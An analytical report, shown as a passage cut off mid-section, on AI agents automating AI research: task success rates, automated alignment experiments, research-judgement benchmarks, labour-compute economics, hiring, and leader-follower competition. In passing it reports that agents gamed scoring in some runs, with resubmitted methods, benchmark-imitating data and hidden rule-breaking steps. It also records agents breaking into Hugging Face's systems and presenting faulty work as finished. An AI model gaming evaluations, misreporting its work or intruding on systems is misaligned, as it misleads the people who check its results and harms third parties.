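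The agents did best at watching, explaining and reporting, and worst at building things. The monitoring figure may be less impressive than it looks, because training runs go normally most of the time. It matters most that the agent notices a rare fault, such as the bug in SmolLM3 that left the loss looking normal for a trillion tokens, and an average over all monitoring tasks can't show whether it does.

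The length of a task seems to matter less than its kind. If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square its chance of success, so a 46% success rate would fall to about 21%. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of the longer tasks. Agents are probably better suited to some tasks than others, regardless of length, although researchers may also be more careful about which long tasks they give them.

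The agents also fail at many short tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used the companies' own data to find the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. It was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for vague or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. On a benchmark from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% on tasks that take a person four hours.

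Part of this gap may arise because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer. A specialist might be up to ten times as fast, which would turn four hours into 24 minutes. But newer models should do better than Mythos Preview. Naam extrapolates from their general test scores and estimates that they could handle tasks 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI's agents actually manage, so even a tenfold adjustment for specialist speed would leave a gap of about threefold. He thinks much of it arises because a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and real work is messier.

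Agents that succeed on 46% of tasks also save less than 46% of the work, because someone has to check which tasks succeeded. TechRadar reports that work the agents present as finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. The agents can complete more when people step in. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

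Anthropic instead measures the share of its research and development work that Claude leads. Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 the share was 26%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

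### Problems with a score

Agents do much better when they can measure their own progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train an unwanted behavior out of a small open-weight model. The researchers chose ten such behaviors, including lying under pressure, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

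Each agent read earlier work, wrote up a method and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The rules barred agents from training on a stronger model's answers, and the scoring program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

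share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The researchers combined results from three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares of the gap closed and takes the nth root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by fixing only the easiest version of a problem.

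The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for giving in to users' beliefs) and 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a goal). For all ten habits, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours. Anthropic says its agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

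The people and the agents worked under different conditions. The people submitted 30 ideas in total and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents tried 163 methods on deception alone, and a team of five agents could make up to about 60 attempts in six hours. Chen and colleagues treat the result mainly as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

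The agents didn't seem to be short of ideas, though. Agents given one of the human ideas to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same published research, so this doesn't show that they could have managed without human ideas altogether.

The researchers caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others had made training data that imitated the benchmark or hidden a step that broke the rules.

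Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much larger model, using Claude Sonnet 5 to post-train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored close to the released version on the same ten habits. Published recipes for the equivalent stage in open-weight models use hundreds or thousands of times as many examples. However, the ten tests measure only part of what a developer has to get right.

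The same approach had already succeeded on a problem with less direct practical use. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic, nine agents working a total of 800 hours achieved 97% of the possible improvement, where 100% would mean that the strong model did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

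OpenAI also uses tasks with measurable results to decide how closely to guard a new model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its list of tests for AI self-improvement:

- The model gets the code and logs from a failed OpenAI experiment and has to identify the cause.
- It writes a small program that does a calculation on OpenAI's own chip faster than an existing one, with the same output.
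- It cuts the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy.
- It improves an already trained model at a specified task, within a fixed budget of time and compute.
- It trains a model on data from a machine-learning competition, and the evaluators rank its predictions against other solutions.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the company's "High" level of self-improvement capability. Mowshowitz calls its gain on the third test a huge jump. Such tests change often enough to make long-term comparisons difficult. In December 2025 OpenAI was using PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, but it isn't on the new list.

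OpenAI and Anthropic got all these results with their own closed models. A follower could not assume that an open-weight model would do as well, even one with similar scores on general benchmarks.

### Choosing what to try

Choosing the next experiment is harder to test, because finding out whether the choice was right can take months. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead compares models' choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, models then had to pick the one the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed 77% of the time.

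With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may have done no better than guessing. Most of the other models scored close to 50%, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

Fable 5's weakness may be narrower than its overall score suggests. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 were among the 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. Developers might be able to correct such a specific bias fairly easily.

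People also find these judgements hard. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the strongly confident judgements. It reached 77% only for proposals at least two points apart. The models therefore did poorly even on the comparisons that people found clearest. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the model had a proper chance, since people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 did very little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

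In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton University gave agents far more time. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to answer them. Those researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer available to the agents raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of running better experiments.

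Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach. But the team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, and the early retreats and unspent budgets don't depend on the reviewers' tastes.

OpenAI's staff describe a similar division of work. From January to August, very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. According to Infobae, the researchers who pretrained GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every main idea in both models. One researcher thought he was better than the agents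 at spotting good ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

### Why quick checks help

In these studies, agents did best when they could find out quickly whether an attempt had worked and then try again. Chen's agents got a score after about half an hour of training. The agents in the Princeton study had to decide for themselves whether a disappointing result came from a bad idea or bad data, and they often decided too soon.

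The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers eight cases, most of them in biology, in which agents worked on scientific software but couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. In one case, agents rewrote a program that matches fragments of genetic code to their place in a genome. The team used the original program's results as the right answers for 10,000 fragments, and the new program matched them more than 99.8% of the time. In another case, agents moved about 10,000 lines of a machine-learning model's code from one software framework to another.

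OpenAI's success rates don't fit this explanation so neatly. The agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks involving code that runs finished models, though engineers can test such code fairly easily by measuring its speed and comparing its output with the old version's. They succeeded at only 35% of tasks that involved starting a training run, though it is soon clear whether a run has started. Perhaps both kinds of task depend on many parts of a large system working together, so that one mistake spoils the result and a realistic test ties up a lot of chips. A quick check on one small program wouldn't help much with that. The work may also simply be harder.

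When nobody can check a result, a mistake may go unnoticed until other work depends on it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this could make automated safety research dangerous. Researchers might conclude that an unsafe model was safe, even if the agents that did the research weren't trying to deceive anyone.

### Skills nobody wrote down

Reinforcement learning can automate a skill that the people who have it can't describe. An engineer who can't explain how to make a model train faster can still write a program that times the training, and an agent can learn from those timings. The skill is then stored in the agent's weights, where nobody can read it as a set of instructions. It is still tacit in Polanyi's sense, but anyone with the weights can copy it exactly. Nuclear weapons designers, by contrast, needed five to ten years to train each successor.

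Agents already seem to be replacing some of the personal contact that passes such skills on. At OpenAI, researchers with a broken experiment used to take it to colleagues who knew the system. By September 2026, several teams had noticed fewer people coming to their help sessions, and one had stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help had also fallen, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where people were asking those questions instead. The laser builders Collins studied could get such help only by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that had already built a working laser.

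The agents may have relied on written records rather than learned to diagnose faults by trial and error. They can search the company's code and logs far faster than a person can, and some of what looked like tacit knowledge may have been written down where few people would look. Collins would call that relational knowledge. An agent working for another company would not have the same records.

Agents can also turn what they learn by trial and error into written knowledge. In Chen's experiment, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw the score, and a second agent checked that the description matched the code. The agents kept notes on what they had tried and posted their results for the others. The experiment produced a written record of hundreds of methods, including the failures that people usually leave out of their papers.

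Research judgement seems harder for a model to learn this way. Training needs a score, and experts who agree only 53% of the time before talking to each other can't supply a very reliable one. The results of real projects would be a better guide, but they take months to arrive. Some choices matter only in the largest models, where a single trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, so agents would have as few chances to practise making them as people do.

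## What automation does to the demand for skilled staff

If AI agents take over 60% of the hours that a ten-person team spends on a project, four people can do the rest. The other six keep their jobs only if the company finds more for them to do. With 2.5 times as many projects, it would need all ten again. More generally, if agents take over a share a of the hours, the number of projects has to grow by a factor of:

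1 / (1 − a)

Keeping everyone employed takes 2.5 times as many projects when 60% of the work is automated, 5 times as many at 80% and 10 times as many at 90%, so late steps in automation are much harder to offset than early ones. Someone also has to check the agents' work. If checking takes a quarter of the time the agents save, a ten-person project at 60% automation needs 5.5 people instead of four, and 1.8 times as many projects would keep everyone employed.

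Even if the agents did their part instantly and perfectly, ten people could finish at most 2.5 times as many projects, because they would still have to work the other 40% of the hours. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It thinks computing power may also become more of a limit as other bottlenecks ease.

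### More projects need more chips

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much computing power extra projects would need. Figures in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* imply the company spent about $3.1 billion on staff in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates it spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. Staff made up about a third of the combined cost. The share was lower for research alone, because the staff figure includes sales and other departments.

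Suppose the ten-person project has the same split. Cutting the staff cost by 60% lowers the total by only 20%, so a company with a flat budget could run 1.25 projects and employ five people, half its old team. To employ all ten, it would have to run 2.5 projects and double its budget, even before paying for the agents. Anthropic has raised its budget much faster than that, with spending on research computing growing about fivefold in a year.

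### When computing power can replace people

The example assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of computing power. In practice, a team might run fewer experiments and think harder about each, or try everything and think less. Economists describe such choices with a production function, a formula for how much a given mix of inputs produces. A common one for research is:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

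F is research effort, K is computing power used for research, L is labour, and γ is the weight given to computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour costs w, computing power costs r, and the company keeps its costs as low as possible, then:

ln(K / L) = σ × ln(w / r) + a constant

Suppose the price of computing power halves relative to wages. With σ at 2, the company uses four times as much computing power per person, and staff get a smaller share of the budget. With σ at 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much per person, and staff get a larger share. With σ at 1, the shares don't change.

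Agents complicate this because they supply labour themselves. The table starts with equal weights and one unit of each input, and treats an hour of an agent's work as interchangeable with an hour of a person's.

| σ | Research effort with ten times the labour | Value of another hour of labour, with ten times the labour | Value of another hour of labour, with ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
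| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 3% of its old value | 3.3 times its old value |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32% | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 66% | 2.1 times |

When σ is 0.5, extra labour alone can at most double the research effort, because the staff and agents run short of experiments to work on. An elasticity below one is therefore good for staff if chips become plentiful, but very bad for them if agents that can do the same work become plentiful. If labour and computing power both grow tenfold, an hour of work keeps its value.

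Agents can't yet do everything skilled staff do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to get done, some of which only people can do. The share of human-only tasks shrinks as AI improves. Such a model implies that people's time can become more valuable as agents take over the surrounding work, until few human-only tasks are left. The paper assumes, rather than estimates, an elasticity of substitution between tasks below one. It also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments holds research back.

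### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They wanted to know whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development without more chips. They used data covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024 and assumed that AI did none of the research in that period.

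The first estimate compares computing power per employee with the cost of employing people relative to the cost of computing. It gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make labour and computing power easy to substitute for each other. The second estimate measures computing power by the number of experiments it could support at the scale of the company's largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

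A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company ends up using 300 times as much of it per employee. That implies an elasticity of about 2.5. Suppose also that the company's largest training run has grown 1,000-fold. A full-size experiment then costs 100 times as much relative to wages, but the number of experiments per employee has fallen only to 30% of its earlier level. The company has barely replaced experiments with people despite the higher price, which implies an elasticity of about 0.26.

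The choice between the two depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. If they predict them well, a clever researcher can save a lot of computing power by designing better small trials. But if a method's value shows only at full scale, the company has to run a large trial however clever its staff are. Gundlach and colleagues found that some inventions help more at larger scale, which is a reason to expect an elasticity below one at the frontier.

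Whitfill and Wu's own data add little support for that view. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimate is very different: OpenAI's final training runs took less than a tenth of its computing budget for research and development that year. An incorrect ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

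The assumption also partly determines that estimate. If research computing is always a third of training compute, the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes. Training compute then appears on both sides of the regression, and the estimated elasticity would be exactly zero if headcounts had stayed constant, regardless of what the companies had actually done.

The higher estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onwards, and the margin of error is wide enough to include values below one. When the researchers calculated the price of computing differently, they got 0.89. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the important threshold of one.

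Estimates for the wider economy don't settle the matter. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites one well-known study that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one and another that puts it below one. It also points out that an economy-wide elasticity can be one even if no individual firm can substitute capital for labour. A formula with a single kind of labour can't show why some workers gain from a technology while others lose.

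In a survey reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 101 OpenAI research staff said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, these answers imply that losing 30% of its computing power would hurt a team about as much as losing 40% of its staff. If σ were one, computing power would have a weight of about 0.6 and labour about 0.4.

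### What the agents cost

The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from just over $600 a day in mid-August. The October rate comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, compared with Epoch AI's figure of roughly $350,000 a year for junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day in October, or $5.75 million a year at that rate.

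List prices may greatly overstate what this costs OpenAI. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. At that margin, AI use priced at $600,000 would cost about $90,000 to provide. But Anthropic says it doesn't have enough chips to meet demand. If OpenAI is also short of chips, its researchers are using capacity it could have sold, and the list price is closer to the true cost.

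Salaries understate the cost of staff. Anthropic's personnel costs averaged about $322,000 per employee in its most recent quarter, a rate of $1.3 million a year. Nearly two-thirds of that was stock, by TechRadar's figures, and the rest came to around $460,000 a year.

These differences determine whether agents cost less than the colleagues OpenAI's staff would give up for them. Giving up 40% of a team of ten, or four people, would save $1.4 million a year at $350,000 each. That is far less than the $6 million that agents for ten researchers would cost at list prices. If agents cost $90,000 per researcher, the total would be $900,000 and the trade would save money. At list prices, the trade would come close to breaking even if each colleague cost $1.3 million. The survey respondents didn't have to compare these costs, because they don't pay for either agents or colleagues.

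Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that in April the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at list prices, passed the company's monthly staff costs, excluding stock. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

### Hiring in 2025 and 2026

The leading developers are still expanding their workforces. Anthropic grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Its quarterly personnel costs rose from $489 million to $1.7 billion in a year. OpenAI planned in March to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 people by the end of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*.

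Anthropic was hiring while Claude took over most of the programming. By September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code. Rai also reports that the volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. In terms of the staffing example, each unit of work needed far fewer people, but the amount of work grew faster than the staff needed per unit fell. Revenue rose 86-fold between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, about 15 times as fast as headcount.

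We can't tell from this how many people Anthropic would have hired without Claude. The company says its employees can use several agents to do work that traditionally needed a larger team, so automation may have reduced its hiring even as growing sales increased it. These headcounts also cover the whole company. OpenAI's planned recruits included salespeople and specialists who help businesses use its products, and a company with fast-growing sales would need them even if its research team stayed the same size.

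Automation can also create work for researchers. Between January and September, the time OpenAI's staff spent on safety and alignment grew by 77%, a larger absolute increase than in any other major research area. Some of the people doing this work were new staff, and others had moved from different projects. The increase sped up after July, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

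In the wider American job market, demand for programmers has begun to recover. In July, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported data from the job site Indeed showing that advertisements for software developers had risen by about 15% since Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, while advertisements for all jobs had fallen by about 7%. The occupations most exposed to AI lost the most vacancies from 2022 to 2026, but they led the recovery between May 2025 and May 2026. Indeed does not claim that AI caused the change, and developer vacancies were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

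Senior posts accounted for about 71% of the growth in developer vacancies in the year to May 2026. That suggests employers want experience, but it doesn't show that junior vacancies fell. If senior posts already made up 71% of vacancies, both groups would have grown at the same rate. About 37% of the growth came from jobs with AI in the title, such as "AI Software Engineer". Few of those jobs are likely to involve training large models, so they are only a rough guide to demand for machine-learning engineers.

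In Britain, 46.7% of advertisements for software developers mentioned AI in late June, but graduate vacancies across all fields were at their lowest for the time of year since the pandemic, according to The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges*. Total vacancies in Britain had fallen by 11% since the start of the year, so a weak economy could explain much of the shortage of graduate jobs.

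### Which skills lose value

The skill of turning a clear specification into working code has probably lost the most value. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's staff can now try out an experimental tool in a day instead of several. The shrinking audience for OpenAI's help sessions suggests that routine debugging is also taking less staff time. Anthropic's engineers spend less time writing code line by line and more time directing agents and reviewing their output.

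Skill at choosing experiments should become more valuable as long as computing power is scarce. Automated coding increases the number of ideas ready to test but doesn't provide the chips to test them all. Suppose a trial costs $1 million and one idea in ten works, so each success costs $10 million. A researcher who can pick ideas that work one time in five halves the cost per success to $5 million, a saving many times larger than a salary.

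The ability to judge results may also become more valuable, because agents produce many more results and present some faulty work as finished. OpenAI's staff still rate themselves above the agents at choosing research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. People tend to overrate their own judgement, but independent tests such as *TASTE* broadly support these ratings.

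Agents already monitor training runs well but are much worse at launching them. Engineers who run large clusters may therefore lose routine monitoring work but keep the work of getting thousands of chips to run together. As training runs become more expensive, preventing failures becomes more valuable. That could raise pay for the few people who can prevent them, but without creating many jobs.

When a skill loses value, the people who have it don't always earn less. An experienced engineer who spent most of the day coding can switch to reviewing code, where that experience helps. New graduates who can write code but have never run an experiment have fewer kinds of work to switch to.

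### Learning without the junior work

Junior engineers have traditionally learned to judge experiments by launching small runs, finding out why they failed, and asking a colleague when stuck. If companies hire fewer juniors as agents take over this work, they may later run short of people who can tell when an agent is wrong. The SmolLM3 team caught its hidden bug by comparing the run with an earlier one, and an engineer who had always left such problems to an agent might not have known what to compare.

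A company might not notice the shortage for years. Suppose it has 100 experienced engineers, a tenth of whom leave each year, and it takes five years to train a replacement. If it cuts its intake of trainees from ten a year to five, it will still have 100 experienced engineers five years later, because earlier recruits are still finishing their training. After ten years it has about 80, and the number keeps falling towards 50. The company could hire trained people from its rivals, but that wouldn't reduce the shortage across the industry.

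Competition also gives each company less reason to train juniors, because the company pays for their mistakes, including wasted chip time, while a rival may get the benefit a few years later. When agents could do little of the routine work, companies had to hire juniors to do it, and the juniors learned on the job. Now that agents can do more of it, companies have less need to hire juniors.

So far, the evidence for a loss of skill is indirect. The British graduate figures cover every field, and the American data show strong demand for senior staff but don't measure what juniors learn. The drop in attendance at OpenAI's help sessions has at least two possible explanations. Researchers may get better answers from agents and learn more from them, or they may get the fix without understanding the fault. A direct test would compare trainees who had worked with agents for several months with trainees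 who had worked without them, by having both groups diagnose a broken run on their own.

Agents could also give juniors more practice. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, although the company's computing power had also grown. Someone who runs ten trials in the time it used to take to code one sees more successes and failures, which is how people learn to choose the next trial. This would help most with judgement about ideas, and less with diagnosing faults if the agents fix most of them before anyone sees them.

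Anthropic may be the best place to look for an early answer. At least 82% of its employees at the end of September 2026 had joined after 2024, so most of them learned how the company works while Claude was taking over its coding. The filing doesn't show how many already had years of experience elsewhere.

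## Whether automation helps leaders or followers more

An agent that can diagnose a broken training run is worth most to a company that can't hire anyone who knows how. Any number of developers can rent or download the same agent, whereas an engineer works for one employer at a time. Renting also lets a follower keep its own chips for experiments, because the agent runs on someone else's. If the leader cuts off access, the follower can switch to an open-weight agent that is perhaps four to seven months behind. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip caught up with frontier models within a year, so even a small team should soon have a useful assistant.

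Leading developers have agents too, and a developer with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies. Leaders start using a new model internally months before anyone else can buy it, and they can decide never to sell it. Once agents make skilled work plentiful, developers may run short of chips for experiments rather than skilled staff, and leaders have more chips.

### A model with two developers

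Both arguments fit in one small model. Each experiment needs computing power and skilled work, and three numbers describe a developer:

- K is the number of experiments a year that its chips could run if they did nothing else.
- H is the number that its staff could design, debug and interpret without agents.
- q is the quality of its agents, measured as the number of experiments they could handle with the computing power that one experiment uses.

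If the developer gives a share s of its computing power to agents, its research speed in experiments a year is:

R = min[(1 − s) × K, H + q × s × K]

The remaining chips can run (1 − s) × K experiments, while staff and agents together can handle H + q × s × K. If K is no larger than H, the developer already has more skilled labour than its chips can use, so agents add nothing and R = K. Otherwise the best choice of s makes the two amounts equal, which gives:

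R = (H + q × K) / (1 + q)

When agents are useless (q = 0), R equals H. As agents improve, R approaches K, so the ratio of two developers' research speeds moves towards the ratio of their chips. A follower gains on the leader if it had fewer skilled staff per chip than the leader, and falls further behind if it had more.

The table compares a leader with two followers that each have a tenth of its chips. One is a newcomer with very few skilled staff, and the other is an experienced company whose staff can keep all its chips in use.

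| | Leader | Newcomer | Experienced follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments its chips could run (K) | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Experiments its staff could handle (H) | 400 | 10 | 100 |
| Speed without agents | 400 | 10 | 100 |
| Share of the leader's speed | | 2.5% | 25% |
| Agent quality (q) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Speed with agents | 880 | 70 | 100 |
| Share of the leader's speed | | 8% | 11% |

These figures are invented, but the difference in q has some basis. The followers' agents are six months older than the leader's, and the unaided success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so the table treats the older agents as half as good.

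Automation more than triples the newcomer's relative speed but cuts the experienced follower's by more than half. The age of the agents matters much less than the number of chips. The newcomer would run 70 experiments a year with its own chips and old agents. Having the leader's agents alone would raise that to 82, while having the leader's chips alone would raise it to 670.

Agents may eventually make skilled work so plentiful that q hardly matters. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that if agents reached expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A follower with a tenth of the chips could run hundreds of thousands, far more than it could hire. Neither would be short of skilled labour, but the leader could still run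 ten times as many experiments.

The result doesn't depend on every experiment needing a fixed amount of labour. Suppose instead that research speed is the square root of the product of experiments and skilled work, so that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. With the same starting numbers, the newcomer's relative speed rises from 5% to 7%, and the experienced follower's falls from 16% to 10%. Under this assumption, agents help the experienced follower a little, but they help the leader more.

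Extra experiments may also duplicate one another. If ten times as many experiments bring only about three times the progress, a follower that runs experiments at 11% of the leader's speed makes about a third of the leader's progress. Without agents, the same follower would have made half the leader's progress.

The model may overstate how well followers keep up with the leader, because it treats a better agent as one that does the same work more efficiently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes these efficiency gains from capability gains, which let agents do tasks that only people could do before. If the leader's agents learned to choose experiments that succeed twice as often, both followers' progress as a share of the leader's would halve. There is little sign of this so far, since even the best models barely beat chance at picking the better of two research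 proposals.

### Last year's level and today's frontier

A follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's experiments, because papers, products and distillation reveal many of the results. If it has to repeat a fraction f of them, the time it needs to reproduce one year of the leader's progress is:

f × (leader's speed) / (follower's speed) years

The next table uses f = 10% and the speeds from the first model. It leaves out the final training run.

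| Months needed to reproduce | Newcomer | Experienced follower |
|---|---|---|
| A year of the leader's work without agents, by a follower without agents | 48 | 5 |
| The same work, by a follower with agents | 7 | 5 |
| A year of the leader's work with agents, by a follower with agents | 15 | 11 |

The time a newcomer needs to reach an older level falls from four years to seven months. It still can't keep up with the frontier, because it takes 15 months to reproduce what the leader now does in 12. The experienced follower can only just keep up. If better safeguards against distillation forced it to repeat 12% of the leader's experiments instead of 10%, it would need almost 13 months for each year of the leader's work and would start to fall behind.

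The same AI engineering agents can enable more developers to build last year's frontier model while leaving fewer able to compete for the lead.

### What followers say they lack

The leading Chinese developers seem closer to the experienced follower than to the newcomer. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, report that in December 2026 MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new model, M4, a score of 50 out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. Shao describes Chinese developers as short of everything, with teams of 100 to 200 people and little capital or computing power. But a small team may still have enough skill to use the chips it has, and these teams have stayed within months of the frontier.

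Some American developers of open-weight models look more like the newcomer. Lambert thinks they are now discovering how much institutional expertise it takes to train a model that people want to use. He says one of them, Reflection, always seems to have a model coming soon. If the two-developer model is right, companies like these have the most to gain from agents.

A shortage of chips is hard to separate from a shortage of skill, because good engineering gets more out of each chip. Yan said that MiniMax had increased M4's efficiency 55-fold in two months by redesigning everything from the architecture to the use of hardware. A company's founder has an incentive to choose a flattering starting point. Still, if agents can do this kind of work, they effectively raise a follower's K, a benefit that the model leaves out.

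### Agents that write training software

The best-documented example of such work is *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project from Beijing in which agents wrote new training software for particular combinations of model and chip. General-purpose programs such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM are slower than software built for one combination because they have to work for many models and machines.

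The agent began with an empty folder and a trusted program to imitate. It first had to reproduce that program's calculations bit for bit. In one case, the exact copy ran at about 80% of Megatron-LM's speed. The agent could then rearrange the calculations to make them faster. Each change had to pass a test that the agent couldn't edit, which required a real training run to speed up without getting worse, and a second agent looked for cheating.

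In all seven settings, the new software got between 4.7% and 33.2% more useful work out of the chips than the program it imitated. For one small model, it overtook Megatron-LM after about ten hours and reached its best speed two to three days later. 雷峰网's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, a survey of Chinese developers' use of AI in their own research, estimates that three to five top engineers would have needed at least six months.

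A newcomer would struggle to hire people with this skill. An exact comparison with a trusted program might also have caught the bug that spoiled the first trillion tokens of SmolLM3's training.

However, the agents had a lot of expert help. They relied on a mature program to copy and on written advice about which optimisations are worthwhile and which temporary setbacks to accept. ModelBest, which ran the project with Tsinghua University, already trained its own models. The largest model in the tests had 16 billion parameters, only about 3 billion of them active, and the long training runs used at most 32 chips. The results are therefore good evidence about training small models, but provide little evidence about keeping thousands of chips running together.

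Most of the work used versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, but some used the open-weight GLM-5.2. The software GLM-5.2 wrote for a model with 130 million parameters was about 8% more efficient than the standard PyTorch version. A follower that lost access to Claude could evidently still do some of this work.

The two settings with Huawei chips gained 15.5% and 33.2%, while most of those with Nvidia chips gained 5–9%. Perhaps people have had less time to perfect software for Huawei's chips, which would make agents especially useful to developers that can't buy Nvidia's. But a gain of a third would only reduce a tenfold gap in computing power to 7.5-fold.

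### How followers use agents in their own research

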